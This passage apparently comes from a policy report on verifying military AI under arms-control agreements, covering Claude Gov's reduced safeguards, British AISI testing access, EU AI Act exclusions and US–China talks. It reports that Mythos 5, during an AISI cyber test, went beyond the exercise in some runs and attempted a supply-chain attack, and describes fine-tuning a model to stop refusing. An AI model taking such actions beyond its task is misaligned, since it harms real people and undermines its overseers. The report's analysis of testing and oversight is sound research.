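| Further training | Documented, but without scores | No, but testers could train the public model further to estimate the effect |
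| Classified data in the weights | Possible only; Anthropic planned prototypes trained on Defense Department data | No |
| Connected tools | Documented in outline, through Palantir | No, but testers could connect tools of their own |
| Computing budget | Possible only | No, but testers could measure how much the public model gains from more computing |
| Update date | Separate approval documented; length of any delay unknown | No |

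Every answer in the last column is "no." Tests of the public version can help estimate the effect of a difference, but they cannot show whether the difference exists.

Safeguards are the best-documented difference. Anthropic trains the commercial model to behave safely, runs software that watches for harmful activity and can sometimes intervene, and requires customers to accept a usage policy. Claude Gov differs on all three points. It refuses less often when handling classified material. Its monitoring software gives each prompt a risk score but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The policy for military users permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The two remaining bans existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them.

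In 2025, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, were using the commercial version of Claude, whose safeguards caused it to refuse some of their prompts. A tester could easily have mistaken these refusals for inability. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission.

In its complaint, Anthropic describes Claude Gov as a "custom fine-tuned version" for classified networks. It advertised the model as better at understanding intelligence documents, cybersecurity data and languages important to national security, but without published scores, outsiders cannot tell how large these gains were.

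Claude certainly read classified documents, since Anthropic designed Claude Gov to handle them, but that does not mean anyone trained the weights on them. Anthropic describes its work under the July 2025 agreement mainly as identifying ways the Pentagon could use Claude, with a prototype to come later. Training on classified documents would affect how safely the Pentagon could open the weights to an inspector.

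Anthropic mentions processing complex data, identifying trends and reviewing documents, but the databases and programs that Claude could reach on classified networks are not public. These tools could affect Claude's abilities more than the further training. In the GPT-4 Turbo example described earlier, better tools alone accounted for most of the gain. A model also often solves harder problems when its user pays for longer reasoning or many attempts, so a foreign institute with a modest computing budget could easily underrate a model that an army runs at great expense.

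The military may be using an older or newer Claude model than the public. Before the Pentagon puts a new model into use, it and the cloud companies run their own security tests and evaluations, and Anthropic only responds to feedback and requests. The military could therefore be using an older model while these tests are under way. In April 2026, however, Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, and gave it only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. According to news reports cited in Judge Lin's order, the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, began deploying it that month.

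The Mythos episode weakens the argument that military and intelligence models trail commercial ones. For a time, the NSA reportedly had a stronger model than ordinary customers could buy. That would break the rule C_ex ≤ C_civ if the agreement covers only models on general sale, because the NSA's model was better than any the testers could see. If the agreement also covers unreleased commercial models, Mythos counts towards C_civ and testers can examine it.

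### How far a released model can understate a related one

A developer can deliberately weaken a released model to limit misuse, for example by leaving material on cyberattacks out of its training. If an army then trained a military version with that material included, an institute that tested only the released model would underestimate the military version's capabilities.

OpenAI studied this kind of gap in August 2025, shortly before publishing the weights of its model gpt-oss-120b. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues tested how dangerous a hostile user could make the model. They trained it to stop refusing requests, then trained it further on biology tasks with web access and, separately, on hacking exercises. Even then, it performed worse than o3, which OpenAI already sold and had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields.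 The altered model was at most slightly better at biology than other open-weight models. OpenAI considered these results when deciding to publish the weights.

The result was reassuring in 2025 because the starting model was fairly weak, but it no longer is, because newer models are stronger. Eight months later, Anthropic judged Mythos too good at hacking for general release.

OpenAI's method has lasted better than its finding. Testers can use the method to estimate how capable an army could make a commercial model, without seeing the army's version. The estimate could be too low, because a defence ministry may have better data, more computing power and more patience than the testers.

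### When military and civilian uses are hard to separate

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe developed a theory of such cases in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). They note that almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, and that this alone does not prevent arms control. They argue that the prospects for arms control depend on how easily an observer can tell the military uses from the civilian ones, and on how deeply the technology is integrated into both the armed forces and the civilian economy.

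The two properties affect different sides of Coe and Vaynman's condition a ≤ s, where a is the transparency inspectors need and s is the most their hosts can tolerate. If military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors must examine them closely to find a violation, so a rises. If the technology is used in many military and commercial activities, close examination exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement, so s falls. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that agreements are least likely when a technology is both hard to distinguish and highly integrated.

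Military AI models are harder to check than tanks or uranium enrichment machines because they are not easy to distinguish from civilian models and are not confined to a few specialised sites. A tank looks different from a tractor, so a rival can count tanks from a satellite without entering a base. Enrichment machines can serve a power station or a bomb programme, but they sit in a few specialised plants, which inspectors can visit without touring the rest of the country's industry.

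Claude closely fits the difficult case. Satellite images can't show whether a data centre is running Claude or Claude Gov. An inspector would have to examine the military copy, its tools or its logs to find most of the differences in the table above. Claude is also highly integrated. Claude models served disease specialists, the Treasury and soldiers, and on classified networks Claude worked inside software that held intelligence data. In February an unnamed Pentagon source told Axios that Claude would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle".

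The Pentagon nevertheless replaced about two-thirds of its Claude use by June, which suggests that a particular supplier is easier to remove than AI as a whole. This does little to help an inspector, because OpenAI and Google also sell their models to the public, and the Chinese armed forces use commercial models too.

On this theory, a treaty that regulated military uses of AI would be unlikely to succeed. A limit on what any model can do avoids part of the difficulty, because an inspector can test a model's hacking ability without deciding whether the model is military. Excluding military models brings the difficulty back, because someone must decide which models are military.

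A shared base model helps testers, though Vaynman and Volpe's account makes shared technology look like only an obstacle. When an army adapts a commercial model, the public version's score is a reasonable first estimate of the military version's score. If the public version scores 62 for hacking ability, the adapted model probably scores about 62 or more, unless the army is using an older version or the extra training has damaged that ability.

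A shared base could even supply the upper bound U that civilian testing otherwise lacks. Let d be the most that adaptation could add to the public model's score. Then

U = C_civ + d.

If C_civ is 62 and d is 5, the adapted model scores at most 67, which is under a limit of 70. If d is 10, it could score 72 and exceed the limit. Testers could estimate d by adapting the public model, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss-120b, if the agreement let them train it further.

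This bound depends on two assumptions that tests of the public model cannot confirm. The first is that every excluded model descends from the model the testers examined or from a weaker one, which would be false if an agency had early access to something like Mythos. The second is that the testers adapted the model at least as well as the army did. If they did not, their value for d is too low and U is not an upper bound.

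## British access to American models

Few foreign governments are better placed than Britain's to test American AI. Britain is a close ally of the United States and founded its AI Security Institute (AISI) within the civilian science ministry in 2023. AISI studied more than 30 advanced systems in about two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But its known access covers only commercial models, and the US government interrupted that access twice in 2026.

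### What the institute receives

AISI depends on companies' goodwill for access to their models. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test models before release. In April 2024 the British and American institutes signed a memorandum promising to develop common tests, exchange staff and carry out at least one joint test of a publicly available model. Later that year they jointly tested two models before release, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum with the British government in 2025. Neither memorandum is legally binding, and no British law obliges a company to submit a model.

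None of these published agreements gives the institute a right to test a model that either government holds. The agreements hardly need to state this exclusion, because a company can grant access only to what it controls. Once Anthropic had delivered a copy of Claude to the Pentagon, it could not have given British testers access to that copy.

Access to commercial models can be quite deep. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched two versions of one model. According to *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026), it sold Fable 5 to everyone with strict safeguards and gave Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks. AISI later tested Mythos 5's hacking ability without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on Fable 5. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) analyses the model's reasoning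 as well as its actions. AISI therefore had black-box access that included the model's reasoning, with refusals reduced. The published results do not indicate that the institute saw the weights.

A model without safeguards is also closer to what a security agency would use. Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). If the NSA runs the version that AISI tested, or a stronger one, its copy can do at least what the British tests showed.

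The tests of Mythos 5 also went wrong. AISI asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but left it connected to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case it attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. AISI no longer allows internet access as standard in such tests, but a government reluctant to let foreigners examine a powerful model could still cite the incident as a reason to refuse.

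### Access withdrawn and restored

Three days after Fable 5 went on sale, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside of the United States". The letter, quoted in *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. On those terms, it also covered AISI's British staff. Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, and disagreed with Anthropic about how serious it was.

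According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with its directive. The company could not limit Fable 5 to US citizens, so it cut off everyone. HSF Kramer describes the directive as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to a frontier model. Earlier controls mostly covered chips and other computing hardware.

On 26 June the department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the directive. Fable 5 returned to public sale on 1 July. AISI must have had Mythos 5 soon afterwards, because the security incident happened in July. Anthropic had also offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, but the directive took that access away within days.

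The second interruption began in September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) presented the decision as Anthropic's own and reported British fears that only the US government would review future frontier models.

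Two weeks later it emerged that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until American officials had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an official as saying this "has been our policy with every new frontier model". Anthropic had said it was working with the government to offer Mythos 5.1 to more partners, including foreign ones. Anthropic probably withheld the model because the government wanted it to, though it declined to comment.

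The request reportedly also covered Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). AISI could still test a model on general sale as an ordinary customer, but it lost the chance to find dangers before release and perhaps to test models without safeguards. The loss was greater with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was supplying it only to American organisations.

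The White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. This is reasonable when a model can find flaws in widely used software, because whoever has it first can repair those flaws or exploit them. Britain has the same reason to want early access. In two pilot projects, officials used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weak spots in British government systems. Chatham House argues that shutting out allied institutes weakens the shared evidence governments would need in a crisis without making the United States better prepared. A short delay for American repairs is easier to defend than a hold with no published end date.

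By 12 October the White House had reversed its request, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Narayan was "very confident" that AISI would be able to test the latest models. But when asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

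AISI regained access. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published on 2 December, reports results from the institute's pre-release tests. One of the models was a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). Anthropic released the finished model on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so AISI probably received the pre-release version in the four weeks after the White House's reversal. The institute also tested a newer model under the codename Derwent and did not disclose its developer.

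Conner raised the question of whether the unpublished American framework bars companies from sharing models with foreign governments. These tests make an absolute bar look unlikely, unless officials made an exception for Britain. The framework could still require American consent for each model, or require American tests to come first. Even a rule about order could leave British testers with little or no time. Suppose a developer finishes a model 40 days before release. If American officials test it alone for 30 days, British testers have ten days left, and if the developer brings the release forward by ten days, they have none.

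### How allies share secret technology

Britain's civilian institute has no right to test American military models, but the British armed forces and intelligence agencies do share secret technology with the United States. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) considers what the British and American institutes could give to an international network of similar bodies. Its criteria are whether the information belongs to a company and whether a leak would help someone build or misuse a more capable model. Testing standards can easily be shared under these criteria, but Thurnherr would by default withhold weights and access to unreleased models from the network. The institutes might still share these with particular trusted allies.

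AISI receives unreleased models from American companies, but it describes its May 2026 agreement with Australia's institute as covering good practice in evaluation and the sharing of research findings.

Military sharing goes further under AUKUS, a defence partnership that Australia, Britain and the United States announced in 2021. It covers technologies including AI and autonomy, as well as submarines. In a trial in England in April 2023, the three countries flew drones together to detect and track military targets. They retrained AI models mid-flight and exchanged models with one another. In December 2023 their defence ministers announced plans to use AI on maritime patrol aircraft to process data from each country's sonobuoys, floating sensors that detect submarines by sound.

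The partners in such a project may learn a great deal about a military model, because they help to build or operate it. But each government chooses what to contribute. Write C_sh for the ability of the best military model that an ally shares. The partner then knows that

C ≥ max(C_civ, C_sh).

If the best civilian model scores 62 and the best shared military model scores 71, the ally's capability is at least 71, but it could be 95 if the ally has withheld a stronger model. AUKUS can therefore raise the minimum estimate of the ally's capability without establishing a maximum.

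The Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, grew out of a 1946 British–American agreement on intercepted communications. The five countries share a great deal, but each can withhold material. American officials, for example, can mark a document "NOFORN", which forbids its release to any foreigner, including allies. The partners' cybersecurity agencies have jointly published advice on deploying AI securely. It is not publicly known whether their intelligence agencies exchange AI models.

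This sharing relies partly on security clearances. Before a government lets someone see secrets, it investigates that person's finances, criminal record and foreign connections. Even with the right clearance, a person may see only the information they need for their work. Allies sign agreements to protect each other's secrets to similar standards and to recognise each other's clearances. A British official who leaks American secrets can go to prison in Britain.

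Allies also follow a rule called originator control, under which the state that supplies a secret decides who else may receive it. When the United States paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine in March 2025, it reportedly told allies not to pass on American intelligence either. If the NSA let British officials test a classified model, they could not give the results to Germany or publish them without American permission.

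An ally is therefore poorly placed to vouch for American models to other countries. Suppose Britain learned through secret channels that no American military model exceeded a treaty limit. It could not tell China without Washington's agreement, and even if Washington agreed, China would have little reason to believe a close American ally.

Security clearances and originator control would not work for a rival's inspectors. A clearance is evidence of loyalty to the government that grants it, so a Chinese clearance would only confirm the loyalty to China that worries the Pentagon. Originator control restricts passing a secret to others, but a rival can do damage by using the secret itself. An inspector who discovered that a targeting model fails in snow would only have to tell his own government. Allies also have a reason to follow the rule because breaking it could end their steady supply of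 intelligence, which a rival does not receive.

In Coe and Vaynman's terms, clearances and originator control increase the transparency a state can safely allow, but only towards its allies. The British case is therefore weak evidence for what the United States might show China. Even though the United States can safely be very transparent with Britain, it has given Britain access only to selected military projects and no published right of inspection.

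### A scope that can shrink

The Commerce Department's June directive restricted access to Fable 5 by the nationality of the person asking, a criterion that none of the four exclusion rules described earlier uses. Fable 5 was a company's product, on general sale and running on commercial servers, and nobody had listed it as a military version. Foreign testers could have examined it under any of the four rules, but the directive denied them access for 18 days.

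An agreement to test "commercial models" could lose much of its value, without anyone amending the text, if a government restricts its country's strongest models to its own citizens. Suppose a country's companies offer two models, which score 62 and 78, and the country has no stronger model. Foreign testers can establish that the country's capability is at least 78. If the government then restricts the stronger model, they can examine only the one that scores 62. They still have their old result, but if a successor scoring 90 appears under the same restriction, they learn nothing about it. Governments have most reason to restrict the models with the most dangerous abilities, which are also the ones testers most need to examine.

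Britain regained access because it had a minister who could lobby Washington and an alliance that Washington valued, neither of which a rival would have. Some governments have concluded that they need their own models. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* reports that the directive intensified existing ambitions for "AI sovereignty", and RUSI notes that British companies, including the arms maker BAE Systems, plan to design a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Such a model would make Britain less dependent on American decisions, but Britain might also be inclined to exclude it from foreign testing because an arms maker had helped design it.

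Drafters could limit the damage by providing that any model a company has offered to customers stays open to testing, even if the government later restricts its sale. Washington would then have to let foreign inspectors examine a model it had forbidden to foreign customers, which it would probably refuse to do for a rival. A more modest clause would require 30 days' notice before a government withdrew a model, so that testers could finish their work. At a minimum, each side could promise to report every withdrawal. The testers would not recover the missing score, but they would know their lower bound might be out of date.

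## Civilian-only scope in European law and a proposed AI organisation

Britain's access to American models depends on informal promises, whereas European lawmakers have written civilian-only limits into public legal texts. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 exempts military, defence and national-security purposes. In the same year the Council of Europe, a separate human-rights organisation with 46 member states, opened for signature a treaty on AI that excludes national defence. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a worldwide organisation to oversee only civilian AI. One reason for the proposal was that companies seemed to be ahead of governments in building advanced models, a premise that now needs more care.

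### What "exclusively" means in the EU AI Act

Under Article 2(3), the AI Act does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far" as someone, whether a ministry or a private company, sells, deploys or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, but the updated text in *Article 2 Scope* keeps the exclusion.

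The words "in so far" suggest that the exemption depends on the purpose of each sale or use, and recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, supports this reading. The same product can therefore be covered by the Act for some purposes and exempt for others. The word "exclusively" could also be read as a test of the whole product, so that a system would lose its exemption as soon as anyone used it for civilian work.

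| What happens to an AI system | Where the Act applies |
|---|---|
| A company sells it only to defence ministries, for military use | Nowhere |
| A company sells it to defence ministries and to hospitals | To the company and the hospitals, but not to the ministries' military use |
| An army buys a system designed for civilians and plans air strikes with it | To the civilian product, but not to the planning of air strikes |
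| An army lends its own mapping system to flood rescuers for a week | To the rescue work, and whoever uses the system there must make sure it complies |

Because the Act treats police work as a civilian purpose, a company that sells the same face-recognition system to an intelligence service and a police force has to comply with it.

This rule depends on purpose, so the Act would still cover Heron, the invented model in the earlier example, as a public product even if an army also ran it.

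The Act does not define a military purpose. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (2022) asked whether the exclusion in an early draft covered a product that a company developed on its own initiative to sell only to armed forces, and whether it covered activities without lethal force, such as peacekeeping. The exclusion in the final text covers the company's product because it applies to any type of entity. It probably also covers peacekeeping, since recital 24 refers to military AI beyond the use of lethal force.

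National security is harder to separate from civilian work. *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, Verfassungsblog, 2024) compares national security with public security, which the Act covers. EU law defines both as protecting society's fundamental interests, and terrorism can threaten either. In a 2020 ruling on data retention, the EU's Court of Justice distinguished threats to national security by their seriousness and specific circumstances. A company selling a surveillance system can hardly predict how serious the threats facing its customer will be.

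Vogiatzoglou also argues that the exclusion conflicts with that ruling. The court confined the national-security exception to purely governmental activity, whereas the AI Act's exclusion extends to private companies. If the court applied the same reasoning to the Act, the Act could cover some contractors' systems.

### Whether the exclusion covers general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations has "high impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that providers of such models must assess and reduce these risks throughout a model's life, including before release. These duties are the Act's nearest equivalent to the tests that the American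 and British institutes run, so it matters whether the military exclusion removes them.

The military exemption in Article 2(3) mentions only AI systems. Under recital 97 of the Act, quoted in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems. Two later paragraphs of Article 2, on scientific research and on testing before release, exempt "AI systems or AI models", so legislators evidently knew how to exempt models but did not do so in the military paragraph. On a literal reading, a company that supplied a general-purpose model to a European defence ministry would owe the usual duties for the model, even though the ministry's finished system was exempt.

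A defence ministry could reasonably reply that Article 2(3) opens with a broader sentence, which says the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security and is not confined to systems. It could add that it would be strange to exempt a targeting system but let civilian regulators examine the model that performs most of its functions. Christoph Winter, director of the Institute for Law & AI and general editor of a legal commentary on the Act, says that many of the most important provisions on general-purpose AI "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation", and this appears to be one of them.

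The dispute matters little for a model on general sale, which the Act covers even if an army also buys it. It matters most for a product like Claude Gov, a general-purpose model adapted for government customers. If a company sold such a model only to European security agencies, the literal reading would require the company to assess the model's systemic risks, while the ministry's reading would leave any assessment to the agencies. A model that a ministry trained for itself would probably be outside the Act on either reading, because the rules for general-purpose models apply when someone places a model on the market, which the Act defines as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity.

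The Act also has geographic limits. An American company that supplies a model only to the Pentagon does not place it on the EU market. Article 2(3) also exempts a system kept outside the EU if Europeans use its output only for military, defence or national-security purposes, as when an American system produces analysis for the Polish army. Even on the literal reading, European regulators would learn little about models that only the US government uses.

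### Security and defence in the Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's convention requires states that join it to keep their use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The EU and eleven states outside the Council, including the United States, Israel and Japan, helped negotiate it. The drafters treated national security and national defence differently.

A party "is not required to apply" the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, but may choose to, according to the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the treaty. Other international law still binds the party, so a surveillance programme that interferes with human rights must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. The convention still covers dual-use systems when they are used for purposes other than national security,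 as well as police work that does not involve national security.

The drafters excluded national defence outright, using wording from the Council's Statute, which places defence outside the organisation's scope. The exclusion has no conditions about purposes or proportionality, although the explanatory report says other international law still covers military AI.

Suppose an intelligence service uses a model to sort intercepted emails, and an army uses the same model to select targets. The government could choose to apply the convention to the email sorting, and human-rights law would apply either way. The convention does not offer that choice for the army's targeting, so the government would have to look to other law, such as the law of armed conflict.

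The optional wording could be useful in an access agreement because it would let a government withhold its intelligence models from testers but still submit one if it chose. A submitted model could raise the lower bound on the country's capability but would not provide an upper bound, as with the military models that allies share through AUKUS.

The convention would give a foreign tester little legal basis for access, even to civilian AI. Each party chooses its own measures, and the explanatory report allows these to include non-binding guidance.

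### Missing rules and missing models

Exclusions like these are common outside Europe too. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, examined rules in jurisdictions without a leading AI developer, including Brazil, India, Japan, Kenya and the EU. They report that exclusions comparable to the AI Act's "recur across the sample". This is evidence that the practice is widespread, but they mention it only while explaining their methods and don't count how many jurisdictions have such exclusions.

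Schwab and colleagues left defence and national security out of their own mapping. Governments often keep their rules in these fields unpublished, so a researcher who finds no rule cannot tell whether it is secret or does not exist. On civilian topics, the team recorded a "confirmed absence" only after a researcher had searched every class of source and an outside expert had reviewed the results. If the search was incomplete, they recorded "coverage uncertain". No search of public documents could meet the standard for "confirmed absence" in defence.

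An inspector looking for a forbidden model faces the same difficulty. Let p be the inspector's initial estimate of the chance that a country has such a model, and let q be the chance that the inspection would find the model if it existed. If the inspection finds nothing, and inspectors never mistake a permitted model for a forbidden one, the chance becomes

p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + 1 − p].

Suppose p is 30%. If an inspection with an 80% chance of finding the model found nothing, the estimate would fall to about 8%. If the forbidden model would be at a military site, and inspectors cannot enter those sites or test military models, q is close to zero and the estimate stays at about 30%. Inspecting more civilian data centres would not help, because the model is unlikely to be there. In the mapping team's terms, this case would be "coverage uncertain".

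Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the provisions they mapped were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required model developers to evaluate their models. Repealing the military exclusions in those jurisdictions would therefore not impose such a requirement on military developers.

### An organisation that certifies countries

Trager and colleagues proposed an International AI Organization that would work through national regulators. Member states would agree on minimum safety standards for civilian AI and make their own companies follow them. The organisation would then check each country's oversight against the standards and certify the country if it complied, but would not certify companies or individual AI projects.

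Members could enforce the certificate through trade, by banning imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries and by no longer exporting specialised chips to those countries. The idea comes partly from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well states oversee their airlines and publishes the results. The United States can then bar a country's airlines if it finds that country's oversight inadequate. Countries that want their airlines to fly there therefore have a strong reason to meet the standards.

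Trager and colleagues suggest that the organisation could require members to write these trade restrictions into their own laws. A country that kept trading freely with an uncertified partner would then risk its own certificate.

Certifying countries is also meant to protect company secrets. A national regulator oversees the country's developers, so foreign officials don't need to examine their models. Trager and colleagues warn that some states may try to use a monitoring organisation to obtain a leading laboratory's technology. Countries that lack expertise could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

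Under this design, a certificate would show that a country adequately oversaw its AI companies, but a foreign government would not necessarily learn any model's score, as it could from a model test. It might know that the American regulator tested models thoroughly without knowing C_civ, the ability of the best civilian model. It would learn even less about military models from the certificate.

The proposal also contains two definitions of civilian AI. The first depends on who builds it, and excludes only AI "built under the direct authority of the state" for sensitive purposes such as intelligence. The second depends on the "application context". The two would classify Claude Gov differently, because a private company built it and soldiers used it. The first definition might require the American regulator to oversee Claude Gov, which the Pentagon would probably oppose. The second would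 let a government take a powerful model outside the scheme by reserving it for the armed forces.

Trager and colleagues left military AI out of their proposal because they wanted governments to regulate civilian AI first, while pursuing military limits in parallel. They expected serious dangers to appear first in civilian AI because companies appeared to be building most of the leading models. Governments were already discussing domestic rules for these companies, which made international rules look feasible. Arms control is slow and often fails, and they did not want it to delay everything else. They still considered military AI dangerous, noting that armed forces control most of humanity's most dangerous capabilities and that states behind in a military race may take the greatest risks.

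They also thought civilian rules could eventually help regulate armies. Armed forces rely on civilian technology and suppliers, so safer commercial models could make military systems safer. Inspectors could practise their methods on companies before trying them on defence ministries.

### Whether civilian AI still leads

In 2023, there was strong evidence that companies led in AI. According to the data Trager and colleagues used, industry produced the overwhelming majority of significant AI models in 2022. That year, the US government invested an estimated $3 billion in AI, while American companies invested about $47 billion. The paper said companies were ahead "at least for now".

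Companies still appeared to be building the strongest models in 2026. In NSPM-11, Trump ordered government agencies to adapt commercial models and catch up with what the public could use. He would have had little reason to do so if the government generally built better models.

However, an access agreement depends on the stronger premise that the best model testers can examine is at least as capable as the best one the government holds. This may be false even if companies are ahead of governments in building models, because companies also have models they have not released.

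Pistillo gives several examples of companies using models before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release. Anthropic used versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 internally before their release, and OpenAI appears to have done the same with GPT-5.5. A company can also permanently keep a model for its own use. Because companies use their best models to help develop the next ones, an internal lead could grow.

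A government may get access to an unreleased model before foreign testers do, either under Trump's executive order, which provides for early access, or through a restricted release like that of Mythos.

Suppose the best released model scores 62, the best model inside any company scores 80, and the best model the government holds scores 75. Civilian AI leads, but if an agreement covers only released models, the best model testers examine scores 62, which is lower than the government's. If the agreement also covers unreleased models, testers examine the company model that scores 80, which is the best in the country.

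Even then, the government could move slightly ahead by adapting the company's strongest model, although the company would have done nearly all the work of building it.

The EU's AI Act also does not state clearly whether it covers a model that a company uses only internally. Pistillo argues that the Act could apply when a company uses such a model as part of a system in the EU, unless the company developed and deployed the model solely for scientific research. The European Commission's guidelines support a broad reading, because their examples of placing a general-purpose model on the market include using it for internal processes. But research and testing before any internal use would arguably remain exempt, and the broad reading would be difficult to apply to a model that never left a Californian company's offices.

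The premise that companies lead is therefore a good reason to regulate companies first, but it is too weak to support an upper bound on military AI. To rely on it, drafters would have to give testers access when a company first used a model internally or supplied it to any government, without waiting for public release. Companies would resist this because they often have commercial or security reasons to keep a model private. The government might also resist, because testers would see the models it was about to adopt.

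### Objections to the exclusions

*Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) reports concerns about military systems that later move into civilian life. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital-rights group EDRi argues that checking a system at that point is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how its developers collected the data or trained the model. Frank Slijper of PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, warns that a system developed under military conditions may fail civilian standards when repurposed.

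The lawyer Emanuele Gambula replied that military AI does have rules, because defence procurement and certification standards are "de facto mandatory". This is a fair answer to the charge that nobody checks military systems, but it does not help a foreign government that cannot see the results of those checks.

The EU would struggle to list the military AI it has funded. The European Defence Fund supports projects such as FaRADAI, which received €18 million and includes work on AI for military settings where data is scarce. Besliu reports that no single EU institution has authority to track such systems after their projects end. If the EU promised another power a full inventory, it would have to collect the information from its member states, which control their own armed forces.

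The convention attracted objections on human-rights grounds. CINGO's *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI* (2023), a position paper from the Council of Europe's conference of non-governmental organisations, started from the European Convention on Human Rights. As Vogiatzoglou points out in a Verfassungsblog essay, that older treaty covers national-security activities, so it is hard to justify excluding them from a new treaty by the same organisation. The objection is weaker for defence, which the Council's Statute had already excluded from the organisation's scope.

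Vogiatzoglou also predicts that companies serving both police forces and national-security agencies will have to develop at least two types of system, one that complies with the AI Act and one that does not. "Have to" seems too strong, since a company could sell the compliant version to everyone. But if the exclusion did encourage companies to develop separate versions, evaluators could learn less about the other version from testing the civilian one.

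Defenders of the exclusions usually argue that governments would not have signed anything broader. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* criticises the treaty's loopholes but describes its exemptions as "necessary to satisfy multiple nations". Trager and colleagues similarly argue that waiting for armies to accept limits could leave companies unregulated for years.

The European texts are weaker evidence for this argument than they appear. Recital 24 of the AI Act bases the exclusion partly on the EU's founding treaty, which makes national security the sole responsibility of member states. The convention was drafted within the Council of Europe, whose Statute leaves out defence. Neither limit would bind the United States and China if they negotiated their own treaty. Coe and Vaynman's work on arms control gives a better reason to expect governments to refuse access, which is that they fear inspectors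 will learn too much.

An exclusion also does not have to be very broad for governments to accept it. Both European texts still cover a dual-use system for its civilian purposes. An access agreement could likewise keep a commercial model open to testing after an army bought a copy.

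## The US–China talks of 2026

The United States and China build most of the world's strongest AI models, but neither has agreed to let the other examine its models. In 2026 they agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to open a channel for incidents. By the US Treasury Secretary's account, they also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Only this last commitment concerns the armed forces, and it is the hardest of the three to check.

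### Earlier talks

The two governments first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) lists American officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, and Chinese officials from bodies including the foreign, science and industry ministries and the internet regulator. It lists no defence ministry on either side. The White House said the talks were about AI risk and safety, whereas Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says they focused on military applications. The Brookings piece also calls the meeting a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign-policy officials.

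Six months after the Geneva talks, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the autumn summits of 2026, calls this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two governments had reached. The Geneva talks lapsed when Trump took office.

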